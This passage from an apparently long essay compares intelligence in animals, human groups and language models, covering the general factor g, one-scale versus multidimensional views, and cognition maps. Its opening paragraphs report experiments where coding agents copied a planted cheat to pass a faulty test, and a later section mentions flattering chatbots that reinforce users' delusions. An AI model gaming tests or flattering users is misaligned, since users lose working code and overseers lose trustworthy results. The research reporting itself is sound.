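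Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often cheating spreads in ordinary use. The results are still good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave together.

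Honeybee scouts avoid a similar failure by inspecting a site before they dance for it. Vaid's agents also checked for themselves, but they all ran the same faulty test, so their checks weren't independent.

A team's score, like a scientific community's, depends on which reward is chosen. A team whose members share ways to cheat scores higher than an honest team if the reward is for passing the visible tests, but not if it is for doing what the user asked.

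### Symbiogenesis

In 1960 the computer scientist Joseph Licklider imagined a "man-computer symbiosis", which *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) treats as the origin of hopes that people and AI would achieve more together than either could alone. A Santa Fe working group met on September 17 and 18, 2026, to consider symbiogenesis, a closer union in which separate organisms combine into a new form of life (Santa Fe Institute, *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*).

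The standard example is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria that came to live inside another cell. Most of their genes have since moved to the host's nucleus or disappeared, and the two now reproduce as one organism. The institute also mentions single cells joining to form multicellular life, but this comparison is less useful because an animal's cells are normally close relatives, descended from one fertilised egg.

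The organisers propose that people and AI could combine in a similar way. They base the analogy on qualities that AI systems share with living ones, including learning and agency. James Evans, one of the organisers, says that AI "in some sense becomes part of us". Evans also co-wrote the 2025 article that denied large models were agents. The analogy needs the agency that the article denied, but the two positions are compatible if AI has changed enough since then or if the working group means future systems.

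Two of the other organisers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Alice Guan, work at Google, and the fourth, Benjamin Bratton, is at the University of California, San Diego. The paper on societies of thought also lists Evans as a Google researcher. The institute discloses that Google paid for part of the meeting. The group plans a position paper and hopes to influence AI safety research and regulation. A company that sells AI has an interest in the idea that AI is becoming part of its customers. This does not make the analogy wrong, but the analogy needs testing on its merits.

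One test of whether partners have merged is whether they are inherited together. When a cell divides, it passes on its mitochondria and their genes along with its own. Children don't inherit language models from their parents this way. Developers may build a new model with code, data or even parameters from an older one, while people pass on their genes through reproduction and their habits of using AI through teaching and imitation. These lines of inheritance remain separate, though they affect each other because developers train models on human text and people learn from models.

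Selection also works differently on mitochondria and AI models. A mitochondrion that seriously harms its cell tends to die with it, so evolution favours combinations that work. Companies keep or drop models according to sales, test results and users' ratings, so a model could spread even if it made its users' decisions worse. Firms may be better candidates than individuals for merging with AI, because a firm that combines people and AI well can drive out one that does it badly. But in many of the decision tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the AI did better without the person, so competition on such tasks would favour removing the person rather than merging the two. Anthropic expects some institutions to become hybrids of people and AI, and others to consist only of AI agents where those are faster or cheaper.

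The clearest difference is whether the partners can leave. A mitochondrion can't live outside a cell, and hardly any complex cell can live without mitochondria. A person can stop using a model or switch to another, and a company can withdraw one overnight, but the models need people to build and power the computers they run on. This is more like the relationship between farmers and maize, which can barely spread its seeds without human help. Farmers could plant something else, but a society that lives on maize can't give it up quickly. People could come to depend on AI in the same way. Researchers could measure this by taking AI away from a team for a while and comparing its work with that of a team that never had it.

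## Whether one general ability underlies them all

Most of the experiments described so far involved one kind of problem, such as a swarm choosing a nest, a crow reaching for food in a transparent tube, or a team of agents writing code. But people usually expect intelligence to carry over from one problem to another. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on the rest, and he proposed a single general intelligence, written $g$, as the reason. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in animals, groups of people and language models, and have often found it. It is harder to tell whether the pattern has a single cause in each case, and whether that cause is the same in all of them.

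### How to find a general factor

The method needs many subjects who have all taken the same tests. Researchers rescale the scores so that every test has a variance of 1, then calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. Suppose that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation all correlate with one another at 0.4:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

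The next step is to find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation among subjects as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Here the three tests are interchangeable, so they get equal weights, and the component's variance is the sum of any row, $1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8$. The total variance of the three tests is 3, so the component holds $1.8/3 = 60\%$ of it. For $K$ tests that all correlate at $r$, the share is

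$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

This share is easy to misread because it depends partly on the number of tests. Three unrelated tests would still give 33%, and ten tests that correlate at 0.4 would give only 46%. Factor analysis, a related method, excludes variation unique to each test, and in the three-test example it finds a general factor that accounts for 40% of the variance. Some researchers report the factor's share of only the variation the tests have in common, which here would be 100%. Since the same scores can produce 40%, 60% or 100%, the average correlation is a safer basis for comparing studies.

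Chance also produces general factors, especially in small samples. To see how large these can be, researchers shuffle each test's scores among the subjects, which destroys any real connection between the tests, and repeat the calculation thousands of times. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) did this for five tests. With 19 subjects, the first component explained about 41% or more of the variance in one shuffled table in twenty, and with seven subjects that threshold rose to 58%.

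*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that a general factor describes a population rather than any individual in it. The factor depends on differences between members, so a population of identical geniuses would have none, while a population that did badly at everything could have a strong one if some members did less badly than others on every test.

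### Three explanations for the same correlations

Spearman attributed the correlations between test scores to a single cause, general ability. If each score equals 0.63 times a person's general ability plus something specific to the test, any two tests correlate at $0.63^2$, or about 0.4.

Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative in 1916, which psychologists call the sampling theory. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent processes and each test uses 40 of them, chosen at random. Two tests then have 16 processes in common on average, and their scores correlate at $16/40 = 0.4$. No process is involved in all the tests except by chance.

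In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues published a third explanation, mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another grow. For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. If three abilities have unrelated starting levels, and each ends up at its starting level plus one sixth of the sum of the other two final levels, the final levels correlate at about 0.41.

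All three explanations produce a first component of about 60%, so we can't use it to decide which is right. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric $g$, the statistical regularity, from psychological $g$, a real capacity that causes it. The sampling theory and mutualism accept psychometric $g$ but deny psychological $g$. On their view, $g$ is like a consumer price index, which summarises prices but doesn't set them.

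The explanations predict different results from interventions. If there is a single general ability, increasing it should improve every score. Improving one of Thomson's processes should help only with the tests that use it. Under mutualism, training one ability should also help the others, but only as fast as those others can grow.

### People

The statistical pattern is well established in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that human scores on different tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. The factor depends little on which tests are used, since general factors from separately constructed sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95. It also predicts education, health and performance at work.

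$g$ is only part of the structure of human ability. John Carroll's large survey of such studies found a hierarchy with $g$ at the top, narrow skills at the bottom, and broad abilities in between, such as acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems. Critics such as Howard Gardner object that a single factor hides the differences between abilities.

The main dispute is about what causes psychological $g$. Proposals include fast processing, efficient neurons and a network linking the frontal and parietal parts of the brain. The agreement between sets of tests doesn't decide among these proposals or rule out alternatives, because two large sets of tests could also agree if they sampled much the same processes. Detterman and Daniel reported in 1989 that correlations between tests are highest among people with low IQs. If that is right, the strength of $g$ depends on which people take the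 tests, even within one species.

### Animals: variation within a species

To find $g$ in mice, researchers must test many mice, not compare mice with people. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed such studies and concluded that the results in rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence. For example, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, a broad set of tasks to study individual differences (*General Intelligence in Another Primate*, 2009). Other researchers have reported a general factor in dogs and some birds. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* reports that the general factor typically accounts for about 40% of the variance.

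That is close to the human figure, but the evidence behind it is much weaker. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that the samples typically have fewer than 20 animals. With 19 subjects and five tests, chance alone produces a figure of 41% or more one time in twenty. The pheasant study also lists three earlier studies, each with 15 correlations, of which 8, 6 and 12 were below 0.25.

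In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) pooled 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks. The average, 0.185, is the best overall estimate, and they consider it relatively weak support for general intelligence. By the formula above, six tests that correlate at 0.185 give a first component that explains 32% of the variance, compared with 17% for six unrelated tests. Animals that do well on one task therefore tend to do slightly better on others, but a researcher who sees only the 32% could easily overestimate how much. Unreliable measurement may partly explain why the correlations are weaker than in people, since an animal that is distracted or not hungry can fail a task it understands.

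Replies to Burkart and colleagues' review questioned its interpretation of the data more than the data. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, so finding it reveals little about how the mind works or how it evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar objection in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, although Arden had co-written a study that reported a general factor in dogs. Burkart and colleagues accept that researchers still have to validate the factor before interpreting it as intelligence.

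Validating the factor means checking whether it is related to anything outside the tests. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* compared dogs' scores on a common factor with how much they explored and how attracted they were to new things. Such a link would support the factor, but only ambiguously, because a dog that explores more has more chances to learn. Curiosity might therefore raise all its abilities over the years even if no single ability underlies them.

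Even a well-established factor in another species might not reflect the same ability as the human factor. Animals may rely more on associative learning in these tests, while people are more likely to work out a rule. A factor in mice could then mostly reflect how quickly each mouse associates a cue with food, and a factor in people could reflect something else, even though the statistics would look the same.

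### Animals: differences between species

Pooling scores from different species can produce a general factor that exists within none of them. Suppose that scores on two tests are unrelated within each of two species, but one species averages two standard deviations higher on both. In a pooled sample with equal numbers from each, the tests correlate at 0.5, because an animal that scores high on one test probably belongs to the better-scoring species and so probably scores high on the other. That species might do better on the two tests for unrelated reasons, such as better eyesight for one and better memory for the other.

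*A Modular Mind?* describes, as background, a comparison of long-tailed macaques with olive baboons on physical and social tasks. The two species differed in particular areas rather than in one general ability. So even if some macaques were better than others at everything, this would not explain how macaques differ from baboons.

Within a single species, the result can depend on the tests. The same paper describes a study of children and chimpanzees in which one factor could not account for the chimpanzees' scores. The 36-species comparison of self-control can't answer the question for species in general, because it was designed to measure only one ability.

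### Human groups

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) treated each group as a single subject. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and making moral judgements. In the first of their two studies, with 40 groups of three, the average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.28. The first factor, which they called $c$ for collective intelligence, explained 43% of the variance.

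Surprisingly, $c$ correlated only weakly with the average and highest individual intelligence scores of a group's members. It was more closely related to how well members read emotions from photographs of people's eyes, how evenly they took turns speaking, and the proportion of women in the group.

A general factor in groups can arise simply from averaging their members' scores. Suppose people's scores on three tests correlate at 0.4, and each group's score is the average of its members' scores. If people are assigned to groups at random, averaging shrinks the variances and covariances equally, so the groups' scores also correlate at 0.4 and the first component again explains 60% of the variance. $c$ alone is therefore weak evidence that groups have an intelligence of their own. Stronger evidence would be that $c$ is independent of the members' abilities, which later studies disputed.

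Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the predicted effect. Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, did not find a general factor in groups that worked together through computers. Credé and Howardson (2017) re-examined the published evidence and concluded that it did not support a single general factor. A few groups that make no effort on any task can also produce a general factor, because their low scores raise all the correlations between tasks.

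The largest analysis supports Woolley. *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl et al., 2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found a single factor that predicted performance on further tasks, and the way groups worked together predicted this factor better than the members' skill did. With this many groups, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the correlations. Woolley and Thomas Malone worked on both this analysis and the original study, so confirmation from an unconnected team would still be valuable. How much the members' own intelligence contributes is less certain, with estimates ranging from very little to nearly all of $c$.

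### Language models

In studies of language models, the models are the subjects and benchmarks are the tests. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and general knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Later studies found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a first component that accounted for 79.4% of the variance among 96 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons.

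The general factor is stronger in models than in people, partly because models are easier to measure. They can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which removes much of the random error that weakens correlations. On six of the tests, which had at most 52 questions each, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

A strong factor does not show that the models have human-level ability. Most of the models Ilić and Gignac tested were small by today's standards, and on average they got only 18% of the questions right on a test of school mathematics. The researchers called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement.

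#### Similar tests and similar training

Part of the correlation comes from the choice of benchmarks. None of Ilić and Gignac's tests was spatial. Three of their composite scores, for knowledge of different subjects, came from the same collection of questions and correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. When several tests measure nearly the same thing, the first component will be large. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* argues from its own figure of 75% that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

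The similarity of the tests only partly explains why models' scores on different benchmarks correlate. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models.

The correlations also depend on which systems are tested. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and many are modified versions of one another. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and discarded 85% of them, mostly because they were too similar to others. The rest still had much training material in common. If a collection of text covers both history and law well, models that learned more from it will do better at both. Adding chess programs, calculators and route-finders to the sample would drastically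 weaken the correlations, because each is excellent at one thing and useless at the rest, so the factor applies to language models and not to AI in general.

#### Size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Among 4,395 models, the average rank correlation between scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by the number of parameters, the average fell to 0.48, about the same as in people.

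Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor illusory, because it disappears from a statistical model that corrects for size. But that model also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. A version with the curve but without information about size split the factor in much the same way, into parts with 41%, 37% and 14% of the common variation. The curve seems to have removed the dominant factor, and the correction for size contributed little.

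It is also unclear what correcting for size means. If larger models are better at everything because they can represent more complicated patterns, then size is a cause of general ability, not a competing explanation for it. Similarly, human $g$ would not be an illusion if it depended on the number of neurons. But developers usually train larger models on more text, so size may also reflect differences in data and computing power. Parameter count explained only part of the factor, and Ilić and Gignac found the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters.

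#### Release date and computing power

Old and new models resemble the two species in the earlier example. New models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will have high correlations even if models from the same month have none. To correct for this in recent models, researchers use release date, because developers rarely publish the models' size.

David Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77% after this correction. In Zhu's study, the general factor's share of the variation common to several benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. In the smaller sample for which Zhu had training compute figures, correcting for compute as well did not reduce the factor further, probably because newer models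 also tend to use more compute. A single dominant factor remained in both studies, so steady progress explains only part of the pattern.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is now weakening as developers specialise. Its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from April to September 2024. He says progress over time can't explain the difference, because the models in each period came out within a few months of one another. But the first period lasted 13 months and the second six, and scores on one mathematics benchmark were rising by 34 percentage points a year, so the longer period should have the stronger factor even if nothing else had changed. Each period also had only seven models, and average scores rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for models to differ.

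His other evidence for specialisation is that once he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as models gaining one ability at the expense of another, but arithmetic alone produces almost exactly this result. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, so after its removal each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a positive score on one benchmark must be offset by negative scores on others. For five benchmarks with equal variances, the average correlation must then be $-1/4$. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code, which suggests some narrower abilities beneath the general one.

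#### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that increases it improves every score. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Similarly, a rich school can produce pupils who are good at both music and chemistry by hiring good teachers for both.

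Epoch AI found that the first component accounted for about half the variance in its data. A weaker second component separated models that were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and mathematics from those with the opposite profile. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not also become exceptional at mathematics, but the second component was only borderline significant. The weakness in mathematics did not last, as a Claude model later found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but this could have happened in either world.

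### What the repeated pattern supports

One can compare the four kinds of subject by using each one's average correlation between tests to calculate how much of the variance the first component would explain in ten equally correlated tests. If the tests were unrelated, it would explain 10%.

| Subjects | Sample | Average correlation | Reported share of variance | First component for ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
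| People | Many sets of tests | 0.45–0.50 | 40–50% | 51–55% |
| Animals, within species | 555 correlations | 0.185 | About 40% in studies that report a factor | 27% |
| Human groups | 40 groups of three | 0.28 | 43% | 35% |
| Language models | 591 models | 0.73 | 66% | 76% |
| Language models, corrected for size | 4,395 models | 0.48 | – | 53% |

The reported shares for people, animals and groups look almost identical, but their average correlations are quite different. Models and people look alike after the correction for size, but this may be a coincidence, because Kearns's 19 tasks all came from one collection of written questions and another collection would give a different figure.

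The parallel supports the conclusion that, in many kinds of system, good performance on one task goes with good performance on others. It is at most indirect evidence of a shared mechanism, because the pattern has different causes in each kind of subject. A person uses one brain for every test, and a mouse's health and hunger affect all its scores. A group has the same members for each task, and a model has the same parameters and training data. Thomson's theory predicts positive correlations whenever tests draw on overlapping resources of any kind, including these.

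Stronger evidence would come from experiments that change one thing and measure the effect on many abilities. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, point out that researchers can run causal experiments on the brain basis of $g$ in animals but not in people. They chose pigeons partly because scientists already give them many of the same tasks as people and other primates. Language models suit such experiments even better because researchers can copy them exactly. They could train one copy on geometry and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then test both on law, navigation and music. If the geometry copy improved only on tests that use spatial reasoning, that would favour overlapping processes. If it improved by a similar amount on all the tests, a single general ability would be much more plausible, at least for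 that model.

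## One scale or many dimensions

We can't use a general factor found within one population to judge whether a crow is more intelligent than a chess program, yet terms such as "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" seem to imply a ranking that includes both. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use the name "linear model of intelligence" for the assumption that all intelligent beings have a place, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent.

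The mathematician I. J. Good relied on something like a single scale of intelligence in 1965, when he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later described AI as rising to the human baseline and eventually past the combined intelligence of humanity. Describing this rise as exponential still assumes a single scale, because a graph of exponential growth needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

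### Why human level is a poor standard

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that the meaning of "human level" shifts, since people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once computers mastered it. The term is also vague. Combining a system's scores on every kind of cognitive task into one number requires choosing a list of tasks and a weight for each. Another list with different weights would be about as reasonable and could give a very different number. Universal intelligence is the most developed attempt at such a number, and its rankings depend on the choice of programming language.

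The standard is also parochial. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at human skills such as spelling, but nobody measures AI against apes. People learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic. They can't sense electric fields or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A test based on what people do well misses most of these weaknesses.

Some of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples are less convincing. They note that people achieve almost none of their goals in interstellar space or the deep sea, and compare this to leaving a computer in the desert without power. But a person in space dies from lack of air, and a measure of intelligence could reasonably ignore that. Their example of vision is harder to dismiss. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it isn't clear that this belongs with solving verbal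 puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude much of what human brains do and much of what AI researchers have worked on. Including it would require deciding how much weight to give it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when the range of goals and environments is broader. This is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel refuse to add up the results because they think there is no neutral way to count goals and environments or to weigh them against each other.

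In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane goes further and denies that intelligence has a nature for scientists to discover. In his view, "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". People can think intelligently or unintelligently, and someone who is poor at mathematics may have sharp insight into other people. Crane concludes that no scale could run from a bacterium at the bottom to a famous philosopher at the top, so there is no such thing as superintelligence.

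The first conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow just from the word being evaluative. "Healthy" is evaluative too, yet a person is less healthy with pneumonia than after recovering from it. Evaluative words often allow some comparisons but not others, so whether "superintelligence" makes sense depends on which comparisons the term requires.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. Her *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) distinguishes general intelligence from "strict AGI", which behaves like a normal human on cognitive tasks. Dogs and octopuses have general intelligence because they combine different kinds of information and respond flexibly to new situations. Schneider argues that chatbots do as well, though they are not strict AGI. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they make up facts and tend to agree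 with whatever the user already believes.

She calls such systems "savant systems" and uses "hyperintelligence" for these and any future superintelligence. To turn a chatbot into strict AGI, developers would have to fix its weaknesses and also reduce its superhuman abilities, but they have no reason to do the latter. AI could therefore surpass people without ever having had a humanlike set of abilities.

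This is compatible with a single scale. A climber has to pass the height of a mountain hut to reach the summit, but can do so on the other side of the mountain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree with the linear model more fundamentally, since they deny that intelligence has one well-defined level. They also avoid the word "savant", which has been used to stereotype autistic people, and call AI "strange intelligence" instead.

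The opposite of strange intelligence is "familiar intelligence", which means thinking or acting like us. An intelligence can be familiar outwardly, in what it does, or inwardly, in how it does it. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, measures only outward familiarity. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI stranger than either because both animals, like us, have to find food and mates. The terms explicitly depend on who "we" are. They describe only similarity to us, so a stranger intelligence can be greater or smaller than ours.

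Researchers can make a program mistake one object for another by changing an image in ways that people can't see. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that image classifiers respond consistently to real patterns in the data that people don't notice. Their finding is evidence against critics who take errors on these "adversarial" images as proof that the program never understood the objects. People make systematic errors too, such as seeing two equal lines as different lengths, and few people would take that as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

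One bizarre mistake is weak evidence against a system's general intelligence, just as a high IQ score is weak evidence for it. The mistake can still matter, since a car that misreads a road sign is dangerous however intelligent it is. Claims about AI can also still be tested, because a system that failed at many unrelated tasks would not have general intelligence by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition.

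### Rankings that survive without a scale

The best reply to these critics is to give up the scale but keep some of the rankings. It comes up in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published his debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker accepts that general intelligence is a useful statistic for comparing people, but likens it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good at fencing and shooting, he says, but this doesn't explain how bodies work, and it would be fantasy to extrapolate the score to a "superathlete". Aaronson asks what happens when machines can do everything important that we can, and do it much better.

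The pentathlon also illustrates Aaronson's point. Changing how many points each event is worth can change the winner, but an athlete who wins all five events wins under any scoring system. Suppose that systems A and B score $a_i$ and $b_i$ on task $i$. If A does at least as well as B on every task that matters, and better on at least one, then

$$\sum_i w_i a_i > \sum_i w_i b_i$$

for any positive weights $w_i$. Nobody has to agree on the weights, only on which tasks matter. Dominitz and Manski discard options by the same rule.

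Real scores include both kinds of pair. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five language models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each puzzle in the standard way, a model had to do five other tasks with the puzzle's rule: write a program for it, judge whether new examples followed it, make up an example, repair a faulty one, and work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The first two rows of the table compare models on the standard puzzles and on the share of puzzles where they passed all five extra tests.

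| Pair | Comparison | Can they be ranked without weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 | Claude is better on standard puzzles (87.6% to 72.9%) and on all five extra tests (37.6% to 20.6%) | Yes, Claude is ahead |
| Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax is better on standard puzzles (72.9% to 63.4%), Kimi on the extra tests (38.6% to 20.6%) | No |
| A person and a pocket calculator | The calculator is better at arithmetic, the person at almost everything else | Only if arithmetic doesn't matter |
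| A person and a dolphin | The person is better at chess, the dolphin at finding fish by echo | No |

MiniMax ranks above Kimi if the standard puzzles count for more than about 65% of the total, and below it if they count for less. Kimi beats Claude by one percentage point on the extra tests, which is within the margin of error, but trails it by 24 points on the standard puzzles. A strict rule could not rank Kimi and Claude because of that one point, so in practice the rule has to ignore differences that small.

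Adding tasks can leave a ranked pair of systems unranked, but it can never reverse their order. If two systems were equally likely to win each of ten unrelated tasks, the chance that either would win all ten is 1 in 512. Rankings over many tasks are therefore rare unless systems that are good at one task tend to be good at the others, as language models do. Leike and Hutter proved that no system outranks another over all computable environments, so someone still has to choose which tasks matter. Choosing tasks requires less judgement than weighting them, and people who disagree about the weights can often agree on a list.

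A ranking also holds only for the tasks in the comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Claude on the standard public puzzles and passed all five extra tests about 21 percentage points more often. On 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues wrote, Claude was the best of the five models on five of six measures, though it used far more text to reason.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence needs only this kind of ranking. It requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", so it compares the two domain by domain. Someone has to decide which domains are of interest, but no overall score is necessary. Crane's argument against a scale therefore doesn't rule out superintelligence in this sense.

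Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead argue that such a system is unlikely. They expect people to remain better at some things as long as AI and human brains work differently. This may be right, but different strengths don't guarantee it. Two pupils can have different best subjects even though one gets higher marks in all of them. Lists of what AI can't do have also gone out of date quickly, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores did between March and December 2026. Rejecting a single scale doesn't settle the empirical question of whether people will keep an advantage somewhere.

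### Maps instead of scales

Biologists had a similar problem defining life. Some stopped looking for one definition and placed many living and non-living systems on a map with a few dimensions, called a morphospace. In the 1960s, for example, the palaeontologist David Raup described the shapes of coiled shells with a few numbers and found that real shells fill only part of the range of possible shapes. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) draws three such maps for cognition, which it defines as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information.

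| Cognition space | Dimensions | What is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Without neurons | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime moulds, organoids (miniature organs grown from cells), xenobots (tiny robots made of living cells) |
| With neurons or artificial agents | Agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents | Insect colonies, fish schools, people, robots, AI |
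| People with AI | Complexity of the AI, human control, depth of exchange | Robot vacuum cleaners, chatbots, brain–computer interfaces |

On the second map, insect colonies combine simple individuals with intense interaction, though honeybee colonies have somewhat more individual learning. Most artificial systems cluster together, with high computational complexity but little agency or interaction, far from animals with more agency.

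What this gap means depends on how Solé and colleagues define agency. They start with a system's viability, $V$, which is its distance from death or breakdown. If $\pi$ is the system's way of choosing actions, its expected viability up to time $T$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbf{E}_\pi\!\left[\int_0^T V\,dt\right],$$

and its agency is how strongly $J$ changes when $\pi$ changes. A fish that stops looking for food will starve, so its choices make a large difference. A chess program is equally intact whether it wins or loses, so its agency is close to zero.

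The gap therefore results partly from the definition. Engineers can copy, pause and restart most programs, which keeps the programs' agency low under this definition, however well they pursue goals. Some language models with tools would score much higher on List and Pettit's account, which doesn't require an agent to keep itself in existence. AI's low position on the interaction axis has also become less certain since January 2026, given how OpenAI's agents organised themselves during the cybersecurity tests that July.

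In the text, one dimension of the third map is how much control the human has, but in the diagram's caption it is the human's own cognitive complexity. The difference matters because Solé and colleagues use control to separate two kinds of close partnership. In one, the person can still monitor and correct the combined system. In the other, which they call the "humanbot", someone becomes so attached to a flattering chatbot that the exchange reinforces errors or delusions. They stress that this can happen to highly intelligent people, so a map that used cognitive complexity instead of control would not show the danger.

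#### What the empty regions mean

All three maps have large empty regions, which can have three explanations. A combination may be impossible because it exceeds physical limits or would be unstable. It may be possible but out of evolution's reach, because evolution works by modifying existing organisms and keeps only what helps them survive. Or engineers may not have built it yet.

For systems without neurons, Solé and colleagues reject the first explanation and see the empty space as an opportunity, particularly for hybrids of living and artificial parts. They have some evidence that such gaps can be filled. The region of the third map with complex AI and rich conversation was nearly empty until language models filled it. Researchers have also put robots into groups of insects that accepted them as members, and even a minority of robots could change the group's decision. But these cases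 show only that the filled regions were possible, which is little evidence about the regions that are still empty.

The maps also can't support precise claims about distance. Solé and colleagues say that systems on the first map have only relative positions and that the space is "not metric", and they later describe the maps in general the same way. Only the order of systems along an axis is meaningful. Stretching part of an axis would widen a gap without changing any fact about the systems, so without a unit of measurement, calling a gap "large" describes only the drawing.

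Each axis also combines several things. "Computational complexity" could include memory, speed and the variety of problems a system solves, and someone has to weigh these against each other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale therefore applies to each axis too. A map still loses less information than a ranking, and it shows that a honeybee colony and a chess program differ in kind.

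It can also be hard to say which system a given point represents. Solé and colleagues classify a slime mould in a maze as a hybrid, because the experimenter's walls help produce the solution. Without them, the mould spreads irregularly toward food. On this view, the maze experiment measured the mould and the maze together.

### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers need tests to place a system on a scale or a map, and these tests can make it seem more or less intelligent than it is. In 1904 many scientists in Germany believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic. Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof, even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for tiny, unconscious changes in the questioner's expression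 that showed him when to stop tapping.

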